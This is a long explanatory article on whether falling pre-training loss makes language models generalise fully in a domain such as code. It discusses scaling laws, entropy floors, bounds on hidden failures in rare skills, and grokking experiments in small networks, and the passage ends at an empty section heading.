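# Does lowering the loss of language models lead to full generalisation in a domain? The role of scale and the case of code

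## What does the claim say, and what would full generalisation be?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, four or five characters on average in English. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge corpus of web pages, books and program code through the network. After each batch, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour (billions of them in a large model), so that it assigns slightly more probability to the tokens that came next in the text. The loss is the network's average prediction error, which this procedure reduces.

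Bigger models trained on more text reach a lower loss and tend to be more capable. Some AI forecasters think that a model relies on memorised patterns while its loss in a domain is high, but that once the loss has fallen far enough, the model has learned the rules that cover the whole domain, including cases that appear nowhere in its training data. If they are right, the date at which AI masters programming depends mostly on how fast developers can scale up training, and loss curves can be used to forecast it. Different people hold different parts of this view. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known argument for one part, which is that a model whose loss keeps falling must eventually learn rules because it has run out of easier ways to improve.

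### Loss

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and their average is 1.80 nats, or 2.60 bits with base-2 logarithms. A model that always divided its probability equally among about six tokens, including the correct one, would have the same average loss. Most of the loss comes from the token at 0.01, and raising its probability to 0.1 would cut the average to 1.03 nats. The average gives every token's loss equal weight, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a difficult sum.

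The measure predates language models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next character of a text. Modern training uses essentially the same task, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

A large enough network can memorise its training text, which drives its training loss towards zero even if it is useless on anything else. Researchers therefore prefer held-out loss, which they compute on text that was not used in training. The two losses are nearly equal if training ends before the model has gone through the whole corpus, because each token is still new to the model when its loss is computed. For this reason, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses training loss as an estimate of test loss.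 Held-out text normally comes from the same sources as the training text, so a low held-out loss shows that a model predicts similar text well. It is weaker evidence about out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or range.

### The entropy floor and the scaling law

A perfect predictor would still have some loss. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, the best possible prediction gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.693 nats per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 averages 0.916. The 0.693 is the entropy floor, and the remaining 0.223 is excess loss. Code is also partly unpredictable. An open bracket must close somewhere, but nobody can know in advance whether a programmer will name a variable `total` or `running_sum`.

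The split is exact. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, write it as

loss = H(true) + D_KL(true ‖ model)

where H is the entropy of the data and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out. The entropy depends on the data alone. Adding parameters or training tokens leaves it where it was, a point that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes formally.

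A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training effort. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E estimates the entropy floor. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain however well the model was trained. The third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens.

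Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the formula's constants from 240 of the data points, which they read off a figure in the original paper. The new constants differ from the published ones and fit the points better. The published exponents had lost digits in rounding, and the original optimiser had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, reran the fit with the same code under three ways of counting parameters, and the constants barely changed. The old values still appear in later work, for instance in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

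| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | estimated entropy floor, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | size of the parameter penalty | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | how fast that penalty shrinks as N grows | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | size of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2085 (1293) |
| β | how fast that penalty shrinks as D grows | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

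Hoffmann's team built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, to test their result. The refitted formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is excess above the floor. With the original constants, the excess is 0.25. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten, which takes about a hundred times the compute, would reduce the refitted excess to roughly 0.07, and no finite increase would bring it to zero.

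A model may still have considerable room to improve when the excess is only 0.16 out of 1.97. Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept improving as classifiers after their generative loss had almost levelled off.

The floor is less certain than the standard error in the table suggests. When Schaeffer and colleagues added constants to all the parameter counts to test the fit's robustness, E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. The choice of formula matters more. On program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gets a substantial floor from Hoffmann's formula and a floor near zero from a rival formula, Farseer. It defends the lower figure partly by arguing that a long enough prefix has only one continuation, which is true of a finite corpus, although the programmer could still have written something else at that point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that the two-variable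 formula fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods and has no theoretical basis.

Direct measurement does not settle where the floor is either. Scheibner and colleagues gave four models of one to eight billion parameters increasingly long stretches of English. On general web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. So for ordinary English, and probably for code, nobody can check how close a model is to the floor.

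The loss in the formula is an average over the whole training mixture, and code from GitHub made up 4% of Chinchilla's. A model's loss on code can change a good deal without much effect on that average, so the claim has to be about the loss on the domain's own text.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Memorisation means storing particular training examples or surface patterns, so that a model does well only when it has seen something close. Generalisation means performing correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. It is often impossible to tell from the output alone which of the two produced it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later answers correctly may have stored the digits, or it may be able to do the arithmetic. The paper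 therefore defines unintended memorisation as only the information a model retains about its particular dataset beyond what a good model of the process behind the data would supply.

"How much do language models memorize?" reports that GPT-style networks trained on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise, can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold under 4 gigabytes. The 15 trillion tokens that developers have used to train a model of that size take up around 7 terabytes. The model therefore cannot store most of the text word for word, but it has plenty of room for fragments and surface patterns.

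The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* collects evidence that networks memorise and generalise at the same time, rather than first one and then the other. They can memorise oddities in their data and still apply the common structure to inputs that are not too close to a memorised one. They can fail on closer inputs. For example, a model given a famous brainteaser with the logic changed so that the puzzle becomes trivial will often return the famous answer. Mastering Python also requires some memorisation as well as learning the rules. Python adds an element to a list with `append` and to a set with `add`, and no deeper rule would let a model work that out.

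### The four parts of the claim

A comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 forum post that asked, among other things, whether scaling would fix language models' failures at planning and novel puzzles, puts the view strongly. In research on small networks, grokking means a jump in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted its training examples. The commenter instead uses the word to mean having memorised the underlying rules that generate the data. The commenter argues that those rules are general by definition, so being able to reason correctly every time is "equivalent to models having grokked their problem domain", but was highly uncertain whether reasoning in natural language can be grokked at all.

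Loss does not come into that argument. Getting from there to a forecast takes four separate propositions, and someone could accept any one of them and doubt the rest:

- Threshold: a model generalises in a domain only once its loss there is below some value.
- Sufficiency: a model whose loss is low enough is certain to generalise.
- Completeness: its generalisation then covers every valid input of the domain, however far from the training data.
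- Reach: developers can get the loss that low with the parameters, data and compute they could realistically obtain.

Threshold means that a low loss is necessary, and sufficiency means that it is enough. The first could easily hold without the second, because the loss is an average. Two models might reach the same loss on Python files, one by working out what expressions evaluate to and the other by getting better at guessing comments and variable names.

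It is nearly a theorem that reaching the loss floor is sufficient for full generalisation, since zero excess loss means that the model's probabilities match the true ones wherever the source ever produces text. But under the scaling law, a finite model trained on finite data never reaches the floor, so the question is whether some achievable excess loss is small enough. In an early study, Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Performance on the harder problems depended mainly on how well a model did on the training distribution, and hardly at all on its size once they controlled for that. This suggests that loss is a better guide to generalisation than parameter count, but it does not show that any particular loss brings perfect performance on the harder problems.

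Completeness is a much stronger requirement than ordinary generalisation. The altered brainteasers are a small counterexample to completeness, since the models that fail them can solve plenty of puzzles they have never seen. Reach could fail even if everything else held. There might be a loss at which a model masters a domain, but reaching it might cost more than anyone can spend or require more text about the domain than people have written.

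### Four things that "fully generalised" can mean

Full generalisation in a domain can mean four things, which in programming are different achievements: the model's loss is at the entropy floor, the model is as accurate on rare inputs as on common ones, it has learned the rule that generates the data, or it performs like an expert on every task in the domain.

A model with the lowest possible loss on GitHub code would predict what programmers actually write, including their bugs. If one programmer in fifty makes an off-by-one error at a certain point, the model would give that error a probability of 2%, or more if the file so far is sloppy. So a perfect predictor would not necessarily write expert code. Expertise doesn't require perfect prediction either, since even an excellent programmer can't know what a stranger will call the next variable.

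A model can also be near the floor and still fail on rare inputs. In Python, `7 // 2` gives 3 and `-7 // 2` gives -4, because the operator rounds down. In C, `-7 / 2` gives -3. Suppose that cases like the negative one determine one token in ten million, and that a model gives the right token a probability of only 0.001. Its loss on each of these tokens is 6.9 nats, but together they add just 0.0000007 nats to its average loss. The standard error on the refitted floor is about forty thousand times larger. Equal accuracy across all kinds of input is a better criterion, provided that the accuracy is also high, since a model that is right half the time on every kind would pass a test of equality alone.

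A model that has the rule can still make mistakes, even though having the rule sounds like the strongest of the four and the forum comment treats it that way. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports a point made by the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a task that needs 15 correct steps. (If the steps are independent, it will succeed 46% of the time.) A model could have the right procedure for running a program by hand and still get most long programs wrong.

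It is also unclear which rule the comment is about. It could be the semantics of a programming language, which determine what every program does and fit in a manual. Or it could be the process that generates the code on GitHub, which no manual covers because it also includes the purposes, habits and deadlines of millions of people.

The gap is widest between knowing a language's semantics and designing software. A model might know exactly what every line of Python does and still design a hospital's booking system badly, because it also has to decide how to divide the system into parts, what should happen when two clerks take the same slot, and which requirements are likely to change next year. The semantics determine whether a finished program double-books a patient, but not how the program should be designed. Full generalisation in the strict sense means correct performance on every valid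 input, however rare or unlike the training data. That standard is definite when the task is to say what a program prints, because anyone can check the answer by running the program. For designing large systems, there is no agreed list of valid inputs, and several incompatible designs may all be good. Evidence that a model has mastered a language is therefore a poor basis for predicting when it will master software engineering.

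## Why would a lower loss force a model to learn rules?

Branwen made his argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it. He wanted to explain why a network trained only to predict text could do sums or write poems.

### Running out of easy patterns

Branwen describes training in bits per character, using illustrative figures. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. After it learns that "e" is common, "z" is rare and a space appears about every five characters, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together ("Washington" is likely somewhere near "Jefferson") lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. After that, each reduction of a tenth of a bit takes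 longer than the one before.

Branwen agrees that a model memorises first, because memorising is the easiest thing for a network to learn. It also takes little space when there are few cases. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general method of addition. But a table of answers grows with the number of cases. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a plain table of the answers would fill about one megabyte. For two five-digit numbers there are 8.1 billion, and the table would fill nearly 18 gigabytes, about five times what a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured. Branwen argues that, with enough examples, the simplest model that predicts the sums accurately "just is arithmetic".

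This step depends on two assumptions. One is that training favours simple solutions. Branwen suggests that a big network works like a crowd of smaller models whose individual quirks average out, although he says that researchers still debate this heavily. The other is that the text contains too many different sums to memorise. A model only has to predict the sums that people write down, and it could use shortcuts that are neither memorisation nor real addition. Given 48,317 + 26,905, it could work out the 7 at the start of the answer from the leading digits and the 2 at the end from the last digits, then guess the middle. If long sums are rare in the text, its loss would be barely higher than that of a model that can add.

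Branwen next argues that the loss remaining late in training comes mostly from things that need understanding. "The last bits are deepest", he writes. His example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream", where "he" would clearly be wrong. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit on that choice, and a model that gives "she" a probability of 1 loses nothing. The sentence has 73 characters, so perfect pronoun choice saves 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. He estimates that subtler errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after saying that he is alive, account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

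He estimates that people would score about 0.7 bits per character at the same task, and asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts text as well as a person does. But matching human prediction has not proved a good test of understanding. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models on ordinary web pages. People guessed fewer tokens correctly than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then, and had a higher perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. These models had a lower average loss than people but were still far worse at most tasks that require thought.

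### What a small excess loss guarantees

Branwen uses the pronoun example to show that a tiny improvement in loss can matter a great deal. The example also implies that a model without the understanding can have almost the same loss as a model with it. A short derivation shows how much understanding a model can lack in this way.

At some point in a text, let p(w) be the true probability that the next token is w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. The KL divergence at that point is

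KL = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

with the sum running over all tokens. This is the model's excess loss there. If only one token can come next, as at the end of a sum, it is simply minus the log of the probability that the model gave that token.

The model's overall excess loss, Δ, is the average of these divergences over the text. Now sort the tokens into groups according to the skill that it takes to predict them. Let f_i be the share of tokens that depend on skill i, and KL_i the average excess loss on those tokens. Then

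Δ = Σ f_i · KL_i

None of the terms can be negative, so good performance on one group can't cancel out bad performance on another. No single term can therefore be larger than the total, which gives

KL_i ≤ Δ / f_i

Take a model with an excess loss of 0.05 nats, about a third of what the refitted scaling law gives Chinchilla.

| Share of tokens that depend on the skill | Highest possible average excess loss on them, in nats | Lowest possible typical probability of the right token |
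|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 50 | practically zero |
| one in a million | 50,000 | practically zero |

The last column assumes that only one token is right, and "typical" means the geometric mean. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on each one. So if a skill is needed for fewer than about one token in 200, an excess loss of 0.05 nats does not rule out random guessing on those tokens. A coin flip between "he" and "she" gives a loss of only 0.69 nats, so these pronouns would have to make up 7% of all tokens before the same excess ruled out coin flipping.

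To get the same guarantee for a one-in-a-million skill as for a 10% skill, Δ would have to fall to 0.0000005 nats. Under the refitted scaling law, that would take about 10^27 parameters and as many tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the law. Measuring the loss on code alone helps a little. If code makes up 4% of the corpus and the skill occurs only in code, one code token in 40,000 depends on it. With an excess loss of 0.05 nats on code, the bound is then 2,000 nats, which is still too large to rule anything out.

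If an input never occurs in the source of the text, f_i is zero and there is no bound. A model could reach the entropy floor on all of today's code and still give arbitrary answers about a programming language that someone invents tomorrow.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove a comparable guarantee for actual tasks that can be solved from next-word probabilities. For example, a system can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" to the end and checking whether "good" or "boring" is more likely to follow. If a model's excess loss is ε, its extra error on such a task is at most proportional to the square root of ε, so reducing the excess loss to a quarter only halves the extra error that the theorem allows. The guarantee is weaker for rarer kinds of text because, in the worst case, all the excess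 loss comes from the texts that matter to the task.

A model can even have a very low loss on an input that it is bound to get wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to repeat it. The paper's proof covers most current Transformers, the standard architecture for language models. In these networks, changing one symbol of a very long input hardly changes the output. If a model confidently copies strings of zeros of any length, then at some length it must fail on a string that is all zeros except for a 1 at the end, because its outputs for the two strings are almost the same. It gets only one token wrong, and the loss is averaged over the whole string. If the model is certain about the zeros, its average loss on that string therefore approaches zero as the string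 grows. The training signal from the string fades too, so more training on it would hardly help.

They checked this on a small Transformer they trained to copy strings and on Gemma 3 4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter model. In both, the probability of the final 1 collapsed as the strings got longer, while the average losses on the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the string early. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must start to fail, so the failure may matter little in everyday use. But it is a direct problem for completeness, since very long inputs are valid too.

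Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers either. Suppose two models take a test with two possible answers to each question. One gets 90% right and always gives its choice a probability of 99%, while the other gets 85% right and always gives its choice 85%. The more accurate model has the higher loss, 0.47 nats against 0.42, because when it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 1%. Veličković and colleagues found that in practice this reversal happened mainly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

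The argument so far concerns what a low loss can prove. Real networks may do far better than the bound requires, since it would be strange for a network to put its entire excess loss into a single rare skill. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a reason for optimism. It builds a simple statistical model that links loss to competence at basic skills, and derives from the scaling laws that competence at combinations of several skills emerges at nearly the same scale as competence at the skills themselves. If that is right, a model must handle many combinations that did not appear in its training data. 10,000 basic skills can form over 400 trillion groups of four, far more than the 15 trillion tokens in the training corpus described in the previous section.

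But their result assumes a simplified picture of how text depends on skills, and it concerns new combinations of skills that the model already has. For a skill that is itself rare, the argument still depends on Branwen's assumption that training prefers general solutions. Only experiments can establish that assumption, not the loss figure, and researchers have tested it most closely in small networks learning arithmetic.

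### The last sliver of loss

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of Branwen's argument and still doubted where it led. He broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by adding compute and data, so someone will.
2. This could go on all the way down to the entropy floor.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. (Could you write a textbook on étale cohomology, a forbidding branch of mathematics? If not, you are missing out on some loss.)
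4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for any of this to matter soon.

He agreed with the first three but disputed the fourth. If most of the abilities people care about appear only in the last tiny reduction in loss before the floor, scaling would eventually produce them, but it might take a hundred successive tenfold increases in compute. That reduction might also be too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

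A rough calculation shows how easily that could happen. Suppose one model has a skill that affects one token in a million, another model lacks it, and their losses on those tokens differ by 5 nats. Their average losses would then differ by only 0.000005 nats. If their losses on individual tokens also differ at random by about half a nat, it would take about 90 billion tokens of held-out text to detect the gap clearly, whereas a few hundred well-chosen test questions would be enough to reveal the difference in skill.

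According to nostalgebraist, the enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. Branwen had written that the loss halved between the two, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and had asked what another 30% would bring. His comparison appears to mix units. The 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73, which he got from a formula in the GPT-3 paper, is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter, though the two figures come from different test sets.

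The gain in ability was also hard to measure. nostalgebraist pointed out that on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. He thought GPT-3 outperformed smaller models partly because it was better at guessing which task a prompt was meant to set. Since the GPT-3 tests used prompts alone, they might have understated what the model could do, or overstated how much of that ability was new.

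His own forecasts have held up poorly. He expected larger models to be smart only in ways that GPT-3, and even GPT-2, already were. He thought they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Current language models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming that were far beyond both. He also thought that abilities almost always improved gradually with scale, but had to qualify this within months. In November 2021, he added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which some abilities seemed to appear suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

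It is still logically possible for the first three steps to be true and the fourth false, because the first three don't establish how much ability a model gains with each reduction in loss. The success of later models is good evidence that not all useful abilities depended on the last small reduction in loss. It is weaker evidence that lower pre-training loss produced those abilities, since developers also trained these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It doesn't show what abilities models would gain by reducing the loss that remains.

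### Branwen's doubts

In 2020 Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said that it had never convinced him, because it felt too much like a magic trick. He accepted that a low enough loss would require intelligence, but questioned how anyone could show that a real model would reach it. Doing so might take more text than exists, or a network might use all its capacity to absorb facts and surface patterns and never learn to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what it would be able to do.

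He returned to the question in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he began in April 2024 and published in 2026. He still thinks that scaling explains most of what has happened in AI. But he now holds that standard training takes a network to the nearest good solution, which is usually a very efficient mixture of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. These facts and shortcuts also work on held-out text, but they don't generalise far beyond it.

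In 2020 he had expected that enough data would make a model move beyond such shortcuts and learn arithmetic itself. In the essay he maintains that ordinary language models still do not implement true arithmetic, "even at the capability frontier like GPT-4". GPT-4 is now several generations old, and he reports no new experiment to support the claim. He also finds it puzzling that a model as small as GPT-2 could beat people at predicting tokens yet be so much worse at nearly everything else. He concludes that the simple story is missing something, and suspects that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter.

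As a remedy, Branwen proposes training enormous networks, of perhaps 100 trillion parameters, on a small and very varied collection of text. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise and fall. The high phases are meant to push the network out of solutions based on memorising ("catapulting") until it finds one that generalises. The essay's source file gives his confidence in the idea as "unlikely".

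He would try it first on arithmetic, setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and measuring only how fast performance on those improved with scale. He would not use the average loss, because a network that had almost learned to add might still do worse on ordinary sums than one that had memorised as many as it could.

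## When do small networks switch from memorising to a rule?

Researchers can list every sum of two numbers from a small set, but they can't list every valid English sentence or every correct program. This lets them train a tiny network on some of the sums and test it on all the rest. In some cases they can also work out from the network's parameters how it gets its answers.

### Filling in a table

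In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, the only numbers are 0 to 96, and 90 + 10 is 3. Their best-known run used division, where 3 / 2 is 50 because 2 × 50 is 100, which wraps around to 3. The full division table has 9,312 entries. The network, which had about 400,000 parameters, trained on a random half of them and had to fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input revealed that 4 comes after 3.

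The network was trained on half of the table and got nearly all of those examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on that half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

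The delay was this long only when the network trained on barely enough of the table to generalise. On a different table, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of the entries made the typical wait for generalisation 40–50% longer. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. The network failed to learn one rule, x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Those runs lasted only 100,000 steps, though, and the division network had barely begun to generalise by then.

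### How a network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. Theirs was a one-layer Transformer that added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, stored as a sine and a cosine. Here k is a whole number called a frequency, and the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
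2. It combines the angles for a and b with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines. This gives the angle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrapping around takes care of itself.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores over the five frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

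With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. With the five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted the five frequencies from its output, and improved slightly when they deleted everything else.

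Once the researchers knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could trace how it formed. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the circuit, while training loss and held-out loss both stayed flat. The held-out loss dropped suddenly only when the network then shed the memorised answers, so the jump in accuracy came at the end of a long and fairly smooth process.

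Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Once a network has memorised its examples, the training loss barely changes it any further. Weight decay continues to push it towards solutions that work with smaller parameters, and the rotation circuit needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint.

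*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a network trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition by using a kind of logarithm. In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) found that a circuit spread across a Transformer changed how it represented the numbers. Yang also looked for a handover from one part of the network that memorises to another that generalises, but didn't find one.

### Low training loss was not enough

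The division network's training loss stayed near zero for hundreds of thousands of steps before the network learned to divide. These experiments would refute the claim about language models if it concerned training loss on repeated examples.

Pre-training is usually different because a language model is trained on most of its text only once, so its training loss and held-out loss are nearly the same. Memorising a passage that never comes up again doesn't help lower the loss. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train* (2024) argues that a model trained this way should not overfit.

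Training loss and held-out loss diverge again when developers repeat their data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained on fewer distinct tokens, repeated more often, reached a lower training loss because they overfitted, although a few repeats did little harm to held-out loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a more extreme run of 100 epochs on a small corpus. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16 and then rose. There was no late recovery like the one in modular arithmetic, but those networks needed far more than 100 epochs.

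Grokking is therefore consistent with the claim about held-out loss. In modular addition, a held-out loss near zero did mean that the network could add every pair. But held-out loss gave little warning of the improvement, since it stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the circuit formed. Nanda and colleagues could see the progress only because they already knew the final circuit, and they had no general way to predict when a sudden improvement would happen.

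### Memorising first is not a law

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. This delay depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The size of the initial parameters matters a great deal, because a network that starts with very large ones takes longer to find a general solution.

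Weight decay isn't essential either. Power and colleagues didn't use it in their division run. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why networks often get stuck without it. A network that has memorised its training data can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the differences between the outputs become so large that the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and learning stops. When the researchers changed the calculation to avoid this rounding, networks generalised without weight decay, even though their parameters were growing.

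Two changes also removed the delay between memorising and learning the rule. One blocked the updates that only scaled up the outputs. The other made the examples harder to memorise by writing each number as a 14-digit binary code instead of giving it its own symbol. The same sum can therefore produce either a sudden late jump or an ordinary learning curve. A forecast that assumes a memorising phase followed by a switch relies on a pattern that occurs only under some training conditions.

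### How much data it takes

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, argue that the switch happens at a critical amount of data. In modular addition with 113 numbers, this was about 2,000 examples. With 1,000 or 1,500, the network memorised all of them but got fewer than half of the held-out sums right. With about 2,000, it memorised them within 500 steps and reached perfect held-out accuracy at about step 3,500. With many more examples, it generalised almost as soon as it had fitted the training data.

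Zhu and colleagues then tried to reproduce this on language, training one-layer Transformers to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they multiplied the initial parameters by ten, accuracy jumped from 50% to about 87% after some 350,000 steps. But accuracy rose much more gradually with the amount of data, from about 67% below the supposed threshold to 80% above it. On Yelp reviews, using only a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Larger networks needed more data than smaller ones to do well, the opposite of what one would expect from scaling laws. The researchers attribute this partly to their simplified training. They suspect that large language models also grok, but too quickly for anyone to notice.

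The evidence for a sharp threshold is good for arithmetic and weak for language. Where there is a threshold, it is in the amount of data, and it can't be predicted from the training loss. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) also finds that data matters more than size. Across 384 configurations of small networks on modular arithmetic, doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the width of the network made it come only 1.2 times sooner. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that size does affect whether generalisation is delayed at all, with small Transformers beginning to grok consistently at around the size where memorising the examples takes as long as learning the rule.

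### Running out of room

Another reason for a switch, on Branwen's argument, is that a network eventually runs out of space to memorise. Morris and colleagues tested this by training networks on increasing amounts of data. With random strings, the total that a network stored levelled off at its capacity, so it stored less about each string as the dataset grew. With real text, held-out loss got worse as the dataset's size approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a network with no room left for individual examples has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

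(Morris and colleagues call this grokking too, but they are comparing networks trained on different amounts of text, and no single network makes a late jump.)

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation. The division network of Power and colleagues had room for about 1.4 million bits, at 3.6 bits per parameter. The answers to its 4,656 training examples take up about 31,000 bits, so it could have stored them more than forty times over, but it still learned to divide. This supports Branwen's other assumption, that training favours simple solutions, at least for a rule this simple.

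Language models can store only a small fraction of the information in their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Suppose that each token of its training text carries 2.7 bits that even a good predictor could not predict from the preceding text, slightly more than the entropy floor in the refitted scaling law. Then 15 trillion tokens carry about 40 trillion bits, or 1,400 times what the model can hold. If the model divided its capacity equally among the tokens, each would get about 0.002 bits.

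The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also towards the high end. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 across studies. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements of 2 bits per parameter when a network saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, the text would be about 5,000 times the model's capacity.

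But a model doesn't have to divide its capacity equally. At 2.7 bits per token, a passage of 50 tokens carries 135 bits, so the same model could store over 200 million such passages if it stored nothing else. It gains most by storing passages that recur, such as licence notices and popular functions. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models are more likely to reproduce a passage when their training text contains more copies of it, and that larger models reproduce more of their training text than smaller ones.

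### A rule that covers only part of the domain

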